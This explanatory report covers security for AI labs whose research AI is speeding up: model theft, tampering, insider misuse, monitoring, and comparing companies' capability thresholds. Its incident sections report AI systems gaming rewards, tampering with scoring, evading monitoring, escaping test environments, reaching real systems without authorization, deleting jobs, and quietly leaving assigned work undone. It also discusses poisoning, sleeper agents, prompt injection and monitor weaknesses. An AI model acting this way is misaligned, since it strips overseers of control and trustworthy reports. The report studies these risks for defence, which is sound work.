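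A model can also learn secrets during training. If a company trains its research model on documents from every compartment, anyone who can query the model may be able to learn secrets from compartments they aren't cleared for. ISL2 already calls for a review before sensitive insights go into training data. A company could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would cost more and might make the models worse at research. If it uses a single shared model, protecting the secrets depends on securing the weights and controlling who can query the model.

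Agents also leave a large written record. If 1,000 agents each read and write a million tokens a day, their logs grow by about 4 gigabytes a day, and the month's most valuable idea could fit in a single kilobyte of that text. Human researchers keep much of their reasoning in their heads, where an intruder can't copy it. The company needs the agents' logs to find out whether an agent has made a mistake, tampered with an experiment or leaked something, so it can't just delete them. It has to protect them as carefully as the research itself and limit which people and agents can read them.

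Secrecy is likely to be hardest around the time AI begins to accelerate research, when a company has both a large staff and many agents. People still direct the research at that point, so the company can't yet cut the number who know its secrets to a hundred. But it must already protect the agents' logs, and each month of insights is worth more than before. Full automation could make secrecy easier if the company kept its agents and models in separate compartments.

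## Protecting research from tampering and from misuse by insiders

A company could lose control of its research even if none of its secrets leak. Someone might tamper with a model while the company is building it, or use it inside the company for an unapproved purpose. Egress limits don't prevent either, because neither requires moving a large file out of the network. An employee or an AI agent may already have all the access they need.

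### How one change spreads

A model that helps build its successor can pass on a hidden fault through the code it writes, the training examples it produces, the grades it gives the successor's answers, and the safety tests it helps run. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that corruption in a model used this way could spread to every later model. A saboteur could have planted the original fault, or the model could have picked it up accidentally in training.

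AI systems also produce work faster than people can read it. Anthropic had this problem by spring 2026, when, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. These environments are sets of tasks combined with programs that score a model's attempts. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. These were ordinary defects, but the same overloaded reviewers would have had to catch a saboteur's changes.

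Anthropic then tested how much harm such defects can do by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that let it cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around monitoring. It misbehaved more than the same model did before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. So a saboteur who got cheatable environments into training might cause many kinds of misbehaviour without designing each one. But a real saboteur's environments would be mixed with many sound ones, which would probably weaken the effect.

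### An outside attacker

An outside attacker can break into a company's systems or plant harmful material in the web text, open-source code and purchased data that the company brings in. Pliny the Liberator used the second method against DeepSeek. An attacker may not need much material. In a 2023 study cited by AI Frontiers, researchers manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned training examples. AI Frontiers also cites 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and misbehave only under specific conditions. That work shows that tests can miss a hidden fault, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers built the models themselves.

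Attackers can also tamper with research through AI agents, because agents act on what they read. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) warns that attackers can construct input that makes an AI system produce results the attackers choose. An agent that reads a malicious web page during a research task might write the attacker's change into the company's code, using the permissions of the employee who started the agent.

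An attacker can sabotage research without making the finished model dangerous. If a rival altered the scores of small experiments so that good ideas seemed to fail, the company would waste compute and drop those ideas. The models it eventually built would behave normally but be worse than they could have been.

### A privileged employee

An employee who can approve training data could add examples that teach a model to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase, or to favour that employee's interests. If the company then used the model for research, the employee would have secret influence over thousands of agents and perhaps over the next model.

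Misusing a model for private ends takes less skill than tampering with it. Companies keep internal versions that are less restricted than the products they sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, lists several kinds, including models without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave for study. Staff need these for safety work, but someone with access could use one to plan a cyberattack. A chief executive could assign a large share of the company's agents to a project without the board's knowledge.

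Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that controls bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged technical staff. Once AI can dramatically speed up research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require rules for internal use, together with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that make the rules hard to get around. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations on its own.

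In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the recommendation, but objected in a later commentary that the security measures Anthropic plans for automated research do not address the concentration of power. A company could stop its staff from breaking the rules on internal use and still gain too much power by using its models within those rules.

People outside the company can also misuse its internal access. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used its models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Its own monitoring had not stopped the contractors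 in the weeks before the tip. They did not get customer data or breach the core networks, and because they did not get the model's weights, Anthropic could end the misuse by cutting off their access.

Anthropic disclosed a longer failure on the same platforms, where its filters against biological weapons work did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these filters. Anthropic later checked the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the filters and their logging had been separate, someone might have noticed much sooner that the filters were off.

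### An AI system that exceeds its authorization

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could contribute to a catastrophe. They include putting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, deliberately doing poor safety research and running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company. Mowshowitz finds many of these a little cartoonish compared with what happened at OpenAI in July, when the company's agents left a closed test and reached Hugging Face. He considers most of the harm incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline. A safeguard designed to detect only hostile plans could miss an agent that damages research while trying to complete an ordinary task.

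The OpenAI incident also showed that a closed test environment cannot be the only barrier. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real systems. The models were being tested without cyber safeguards, and an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on how the environment was configured when it needed several layers of defence. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

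Clearer instructions may help, but alone they are a weak barrier. In a later analysis, Anthropic changed a transcript to make it clearer that the systems in it were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a similar pattern at both companies, where models pursued a goal after their own reasoning had flagged a problem. The Anthropic incidents were limited in other ways. Each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise, and in some cases Claude tried to stop.

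An agent can also distort research by leaving work undone. Mowshowitz describes a project in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but declined to invent new ones, and nobody noticed until someone read the notebook three days later. Declining may have been reasonable, but if nobody had noticed, the team might have concluded that there were no new methods to find.

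### Signed records and inference verification

A company can use digital signatures to detect changes to its data, code and models. A program reduces each file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one character in the file changes. The person or machine responsible signs the hash with a secret key, and others can check the signature without having that key. If the company also records which data and code went into each model, it can list every model trained on a dataset that is later found to be poisoned.

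A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. The file may already have been bad, and a dishonest employee with a key can sign a bad one. Signing also can't show that older files were clean.

Records of earlier versions make it easier to recover from tampering. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began gaming its rewards during training, and Anthropic resumed from a saved copy that had not learned to do so. The company lost only three days of training because it noticed quickly. If tampering went unnoticed for six months at a progress multiplier of 2, the company might have to recheck or redo research that would have taken a year at the old pace.

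The company also needs to protect its models' outputs, because they become the code, training data and test results of the next project. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype for verifying inference, the running of a trained model. The prototype checks that outputs in Anthropic's live systems come from a specific set of weights. If someone briefly replaced the approved model with an altered one while it was generating training data, the data might look normal to a reader, but it would not match what the approved weights produce. One way to catch this is to rerun a sample of the requests on a trusted machine and compare the results.

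While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models. This has caught one glitch, which was extremely rare and harmless. The system can detect at least some small errors, but detecting an accidental glitch is much easier than detecting tampering by a skilled attacker.

Inference verification could also make weights harder to steal. An intruder who disguised pieces of the weights as ordinary answers would be sending text that the model had not produced, so the check could expose the theft. It would not expose a backdoor in the approved weights, since the outputs would still match what those weights produce. It also can't show whether the person using the model had permission.

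### Second reviewers and limits on staff

If two people must approve every change to training data or code, one dishonest employee or one stolen account is no longer enough to tamper with either. This works only if the second person understands the change and has time to examine it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

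A company can also limit what each person can do. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security, which took priority over research where necessary. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

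Technical limits are harder to apply to a chief executive, who can order someone to remove them. They are more likely to hold if the people who run them also report to the board. Anthropic's policy includes some checks of this kind. Staff can report violations anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

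### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic has set a non-binding public target of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. In that state, it would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave.

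*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, describes an incident that shows why complete records matter. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster while Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

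According to the same commentary, Anthropic used Claude models to monitor its internal AI traffic, checking all traffic of some kinds and small samples of others. A METR employee who spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

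Sampling works much better against repeated misuse than against a single act. The table shows the chance that a monitor examines at least one harmful action if it checks a random share of all actions. The shares are illustrative, not Anthropic's.

| Share of actions checked | 1 harmful action | 10 harmful actions | 100 harmful actions | 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
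| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

Even a small sample of activity will probably include evidence of someone diverting agents to a private project for months, because they will leave thousands of traces. But it could miss someone who poisons a dataset, which may take only one action. A company therefore has to check every change to its training data, code and weights, even if it only samples routine use. The monitor also has to recognise the harmful action, which is an assumption built into the table.

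Checking a log afterwards can explain an incident but cannot prevent it. For its riskier tests, Anthropic has added a system that checks actions before they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training because a model could learn to evade the original.

### What complete monitoring costs

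A central log combines information that compartments are meant to keep apart, and an intruder who could edit it might hide theft or sabotage. The company can encrypt each team's records separately and show investigators only the passages that an AI monitor flags. But the monitor then has access to everything, which makes it an attractive target. Rescorla's warning about malicious input also applies to the monitor, because an attacker could plant text in the logs to mislead it.

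Staff may also resent constant surveillance. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that proposals that ignore such drawbacks will lead to further inertia, and recommends regularly asking employees how security measures affect them. Surveillance could also weaken the checks on executives. An anonymous complaint about the chief executive is not really anonymous if an employee prepares it on a company computer whose logs the chief executive can search. The company could require board approval for any search about a named person and keep a record of each search.

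The company could also log everything its agents do and log employees more selectively. An employee who misuses agents has to give them instructions, and those instructions would be in the agents' logs even if the company didn't record the employee's private messages. It would still need to record the changes employees make to data, code and weights. The company would miss two employees planning something in conversation, but it could catch them when they acted.

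AI monitors may share faults with each other and with the agents they watch. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same action only 1 percent of the time. If the second misses half of what the first misses, that rises to 5 percent. Two Claude models may have learned from much of the same data, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If someone poisoned an earlier model that helped train them both, they could have the same backdoor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also warns that models might collude when a company uses AI to assess the risks of its internal models.

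There is some evidence that an AI reviewer can be critical. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review a draft of the August Risk Report. The Next Web reports that Claude called one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. But criticising a report is a different task from recognising a flaw that the reviewer shares.

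Monitors also become less reliable if models learn to hide their reasoning. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning from influencing its rewards, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. Mowshowitz reports that this separation failed in 0.2 to 5.1 percent of training episodes for several recent models. Anthropic had thought it had fixed almost all of these failures, but then found more.

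A company can reduce these problems by using monitors from different developers and having people read some of the logs directly. It can also plant harmless examples of tampering and count how many the monitors find, although this tests only for the kinds of tampering its staff have thought of. For the most important changes, it can use simple rules that don't depend on an AI's judgement, such as rejecting any training data without two valid signatures.

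## Which security must come before which capability threshold

A company can't build every protection for its weights, insights and research at once, so it has to decide when each one must be working. The leading developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each set at least one threshold for AI research. The level of security they specify differs, and most of the current rules let a company proceed without reaching it.

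### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two capability thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and it required ASL-3 security, which covers most non-state attackers. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it crossed the upper threshold, and Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop states from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security at that point.

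Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a single threshold, which Anthropic reaches if its models could replace its research staff or if AI doubles the pace of progress. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry, but Anthropic's own plan for the threshold doesn't name a security level. That plan includes the "eyes on everything" monitoring and "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers.

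Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends SL3 when a model has been used to accelerate AI development and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. It recommends SL4 when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. For models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it recommends only SL2 with some extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google has recommended its highest security levels for AI research since at least the framework's second version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

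The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three main categories of risk. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the Critical level if it fully automates AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on AI Lab Watch, notes that the High level triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical level. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

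| Rule | Threshold | Security it calls for | Is it binding? | If the security is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower threshold | AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 (most attackers other than states) | Under company policy, until February 2026 | Interim protections, with a pause if Anthropic could not meet the standard |
| Anthropic, 2025, upper threshold | AI dramatically accelerates progress | At least ASL-4 (states) | Under company policy, until February 2026 | As above |
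| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI could replace the research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Roughly SL4 | No, it is a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic discusses the gap in its Risk Report and delays only in certain competitive situations |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI has substantially accelerated progress | SL3 | No, it is a recommended level | Google can continue if it judges its security adequate |
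| Google, automation level 1 | AI can replace any team that improves AI | SL4 | No, it is a recommended level | As above |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher like a good mid-career engineer | OpenAI's own High standard | Under company policy | OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI fully automates research, or makes it five times as fast | Not yet specified | Under company policy | OpenAI halts development until it has specified the safeguards |

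Google calls for SL3 by the time AI starts to accelerate AI research, and Anthropic calls for roughly SL4. Google expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. It treats this as a reason against security measures that slow innovation. A thief can steal the workflows too, though, since they consist of code and know-how. If Google is right about the source of the acceleration, a company needs better protection for its know-how once the acceleration starts, but Google's levels cover only the weights.

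Google's threshold may also come too late. A model reaches acceleration level 1 only after it has accelerated progress, so a company could comply and still lack SL3 security when the acceleration begins. Google uses "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may soon reach a critical level, but it may choose the specific protections only once the model reaches that level, which would be too late for any that take years to build.

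Anthropic's threshold has a different gap because it depends on the overall pace of progress, as a July 2026 revision made clear. If AI made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but slower growth in computing power kept the overall pace constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This suits the threshold's purpose of detecting a runaway acceleration, but it is less suited to guarding against theft, because a rival with plenty of chips could get the full benefit of the stolen model.

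### How firmly the rules hold

Google can go ahead without the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of comparable models elsewhere. If every company used this test, they could all stay at SL2 indefinitely, since each would match the others. OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

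A company's binding policy holds only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. In May 2025, days before adopting the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic removed many insiders from the threats it covers. Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt’s Shortform* that quietly weakening a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it defeats the purpose of a safety policy.

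*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is OpenAI's most recent description of its approach. It organises safeguards by stage rather than by a model's research ability: closed test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse when customers do. This avoids having to decide exactly when a model has reached a capability threshold, but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker OpenAI should be able to stop at each stage.

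### What the law requires

California and the EU both regulate how large developers protect model weights, but neither sets a particular security level for AI systems that can accelerate AI research. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each company chooses its own standard, so it can comply by publishing a modest one and meeting it.

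The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which each company names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the company must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A regulator could argue that a model that accelerates research needs protection against states, but the code does not set a point at which that protection is required.

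The categories in these rules also differ from those in the companies' own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the two sets of rules. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no tier specifically for self-improvement. The loss of control tier may cover some of that risk. The security measures triggered by a model's research ability still depend mainly on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite.

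In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has also called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In the same statement, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

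### Why Anthropic replaced its commitments

In 2025 Anthropic believed that the safeguards in its policy were achievable with enough investment and advance planning. By February 2026 it thought that the strongest ones might be impossible without collective action. Its example was security level SL5, which RAND had said was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from the national security community.

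Anthropic had left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, hoping that governments would recognise the danger by the time it needed those levels. Anthropic now says this did not work for three reasons: tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act; governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth; and the strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

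Anthropic concluded that a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did could make the world less safe. Its main argument was that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

This argument works better against an unconditional pause than against a fixed security level. A company's guards, sealed rooms and egress limits protect its weights whatever its rivals do. Rivals matter when security becomes so slow or expensive that the company falls behind, or when the company needs help that only a government can give. ASL-3 does not seem to have reached that point, since Anthropic introduced it alone at a cost it called reasonable. SL4 would be harder, but Anthropic could have kept it as a binding target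 and removed only the promise to pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
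- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company has weak security, a likely situation given how quickly competitors have caught up so far. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether a promise applies. Clear evidence that nobody else is close may be especially hard to get, because companies can keep their best models internal. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company when commercial pressure is greatest.

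Theft could also end Anthropic's first promise, which is to delay while it has a significant lead. If a competitor stole its model during a pause, Anthropic might no longer have that lead. A company that relies on its lead to make time for safety work therefore has to protect the lead first.

### The case for security first

For models that can do advanced research, companies plan many safeguards, such as monitoring, better alignment tests and pauses at later thresholds. Some people argue that strong security must come first because the other safeguards depend on it.

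The first step is that a company can't apply later safeguards to a stolen copy. This is true of safeguards the company operates, but less so of those that society puts in place, such as software updates that fix the flaws an AI system could exploit. Google cites such safeguards as a reason for recommending only modest security for models that help with cyberattacks. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a model that speeds up research, because software updates can't protect the world against faster AI progress.

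A pause in AI research does not protect anyone if the model weights leak while it lasts. Suppose a company stops all research for six months and someone steals its best model on the first day. If AI doubles the thief's rate of progress, the thief does research during the pause that would otherwise take 12 months. A longer pause also gives thieves more time to steal the weights. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a month, it is about 11 percent over six months and 22 percent over a year.

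A pause can still help. The company won't produce a more capable model for someone to steal, and a thief with few chips will probably move more slowly than the company would have. The company can also use the time to strengthen its security. If it stops using the model as well as training new ones, it can encrypt the weights and store them offline, where they are much easier to protect. A pause that stops only training doesn't have this advantage, because thousands of agents may still need access to the model every day.

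The third step is that evidence of safety is worthless if someone can alter it. This overstates a real problem. Suppose that a company starts out 80 percent confident that a model is safe, and runs a test that 95 percent of safe models pass, but only 20 percent of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the company can be 95 percent confident. Now suppose there is some chance that a saboteur, or the model itself, would have changed a failing result to a pass:

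| Chance that a failing result becomes a pass | Confidence that a model that passes is safe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 100% | 80% |

The evidence becomes worthless only if tampering is certain. A small risk of tampering reduces its value only slightly, especially if the company has several independent tests. The risk grows as AI systems produce more of the evidence themselves. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at its threshold for automated research, because AI systems might have manipulated much of the key evidence.

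RAND's levels mostly grade protection against theft, so a high level does not automatically deal with this third problem. A rule based only on those levels supports the first two steps, but the third needs separate measures, such as signed records. Google partly combines the two kinds of protection, since its extra measures at SL2 include checking training data for signs of tampering.

### The case against

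A common objection is that one company's security changes little if its rivals are easier to steal from. Google says the security levels its own framework recommends have "limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. How much one company's security helps depends on its lead, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that every company with a model that accelerates research has a 20 percent chance of having it stolen each year, and that strong security reduces this to 2 percent.

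| Who has such a model | Nobody has strong security | One company has it | Every company has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Three companies | 49% | 37% | 6% |

The figures show the chance of at least one theft and treat the thefts as independent. But a thief will prefer the easiest target, so when three companies have similar models, one company's security may help even less than the middle column suggests. When one company is ahead of the rest, its security is nearly all that matters. If a single developer reaches the acceleration first, the objection is weakest at the start and grows stronger as others catch up. How quickly they catch up depends partly on the leader's security.

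Security measures can also conceal risks. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said that some material important to the risk assessment was so sensitive that access had to be more tightly restricted. Fewer people can now check whether the company's account of its risks is complete, and at SL5 or ISL5 there could be far fewer still.

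Anthropic has a partial remedy for cases where the public can't properly judge a redacted report. If the model has crossed the research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version and publish its views. Anthropic can remove material from the reviewer's copy only for legal reasons, and the reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company. This shows that strong secrecy and outside scrutiny can coexist, though Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

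Others doubt that theft is the main danger at lower thresholds. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it argued that the risks from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, not from stolen weights. On this view, companies should put monitoring and integrity controls in place before protection against theft by states. That seems reasonable for a model that barely changes the pace of research, but it becomes harder to defend as the pace rises, because a thief gains more from the weights.

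### Two proposed sequences

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed four safeguards tied to two thresholds. The first three apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even when AI does much of this work.
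2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.

The fourth applies if AI could rapidly improve itself until it has catastrophic capabilities. Developers should then have security strong enough to stop insiders, outsiders and AI systems from stealing their critical AI software, which includes the code behind the research as well as the weights.

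This sequence puts oversight before protection against theft, while a security-first approach does the opposite. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the fourth safeguard has to work by the time rapid self-improvement becomes possible. A company that needs several years to build that safeguard would have to start long before it reached even the first threshold.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, written in reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, proposed a more demanding sequence. The commenter wanted SL5 protection for weights when AI makes AI research ten times as fast and, soon after that point, the same level of protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorised internal use, such as a foreign state running weapons research on the company's own cluster. The commenter expected a "huge scramble" because companies did not seem on course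 to have this security in time.

The commenter recognised that "ten times" could mean either ten times the labour going into software progress or software progress that is ten times as fast. In the rough calculation used earlier, ten times the labour gives a progress multiplier of about 1.6, which is below the onset. Algorithms that improve ten times as fast, with computing power growing at its usual rate, give a multiplier of about 5.5 (the average of 10 and 1). SL5 would therefore be due before the onset under the first reading and well after it under the second. The commenter wanted SL5 under both readings, but thought it was less clearly the top priority under the first.

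The post suggests a different order. Once AI systems are superhuman at coding and mathematics, companies would first use them to strengthen their defences, for example by writing a secure operating system and finding flaws before attackers do. Research into how the models work would follow. AI might well shorten the software work on defences. But the models would be worth stealing as soon as they were good enough to help, and companies would still need to build a shielded site and vet their workforce, which can't be done by coding faster.

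### SL4 or SL5?

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research appears to contradict itself. Anthropic asks developers to show that theft of their weights won't make even teams backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and suggests that this would likely require security at roughly SL4. But RAND defines SL4 as protection against states' routine operations. Stealing a model that speeds up AI research would very likely be a top priority for states, which calls for SL5.

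Anthropic's recommendation for novel biological weapons makes the mismatch clearer. It is also roughly SL4, and the threat Anthropic has in mind is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A budget of that size fits RAND's OC3 or OC4 attackers. A top-tier state could pose a far greater threat, but the suggested level is the same.

The two statements can be reconciled in at least two ways. First, Anthropic asks for a strong argument about the attackers a company faces and mentions SL4 only as a likely result, so a company would have to exceed SL4 if the argument required it. Second, Anthropic lets developers leave out any attacker bound by a credible safety regime. If the most capable states joined one, SL4 might be enough against the remaining attackers. But no such regime exists, and a state could sign an agreement and keep spying.

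Feasibility probably matters too. A company can't promise SL5 if experts think it is not yet possible. But it would then be clearer to say that the threat requires SL5 and that SL4 is the best companies can hope for. Anthropic came closer to this in 2025, when it called for protection against states as a minimum and expected to need more.

The case for SL4 as a first target is that it makes theft much harder even when it can't prevent it. A state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the model, and states that can't mount such an operation would probably fail. SL4 could therefore delay a theft by months or limit the possible thieves to a few, and either would be valuable while the leader's advantage is growing.

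The case for SL5 is that those few states are best able to use the model, so security that fails against the most capable of them leaves most of the problem unsolved. They have the chips and engineers to turn a stolen copy into a faster research programme, and even the $1 billion budget of a top-priority operation is small compared with what leading companies spend on data centres. Nobody knows the real odds of a theft succeeding, but if a top-priority operation had a one in three chance against SL4, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

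The LessWrong commenter wanted an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail over two years, which may be a stricter standard than RAND's SL5. If each attempt had a 95 percent chance of failing, as Dean's standard requires, twelve independent attempts over two years would all fail only about 54 percent of the time. To meet the commenter's standard, each of the twelve attempts would need a 98 to 99 percent chance of failing. The commenter added that a company might soon need even stronger security, because a state could make an unprecedented effort once it understood what the model could do.

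Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied in the same discussion that no measures could protect a file in daily use that well. In this person's experience, organisations told what high assurance requires usually refuse, then build something inadequate and treat it as equivalent. The participant thought that no company would accept SL5's isolation and supplier rules, and that any company that did would fall behind its competitors. The participant preferred that companies prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that they would do that either, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

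This is one person's experience, but it fits the disagreement among RAND's experts, some of whom thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, reaching SL5 on paper would give false confidence. A company could reduce that risk by maintaining the strongest security it can sustain and also planning what it and its government would do the day after a theft.

| Point in the acceleration | Google | Anthropic, version 3.4 | LessWrong commenter |
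|---|---|---|---|
| Progress substantially faster, about twofold for Anthropic | SL3 | Roughly SL4 | No level given |
| AI research ten times as fast | SL3, until full automation | Roughly SL4 | SL5, first for weights, then for insights and internal use |
| Full automation | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Possibly more than SL5 |

The two companies and the commenter agree that security should rise with research ability, but they differ by as much as two security levels for the same ability. Some of this difference reflects different assumptions about what a thief could do with the weights alone. Google's level for the onset makes most sense if a stolen model is of limited use without the company's workflows, and the commenter's if the weights provide most of the advantage.

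### Earlier thresholds

Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but its 2025 policy already had them. Besides the threshold for an entry-level researcher, that policy included a checkpoint at which a model could complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. Testing a model on tasks of known length is much simpler than estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

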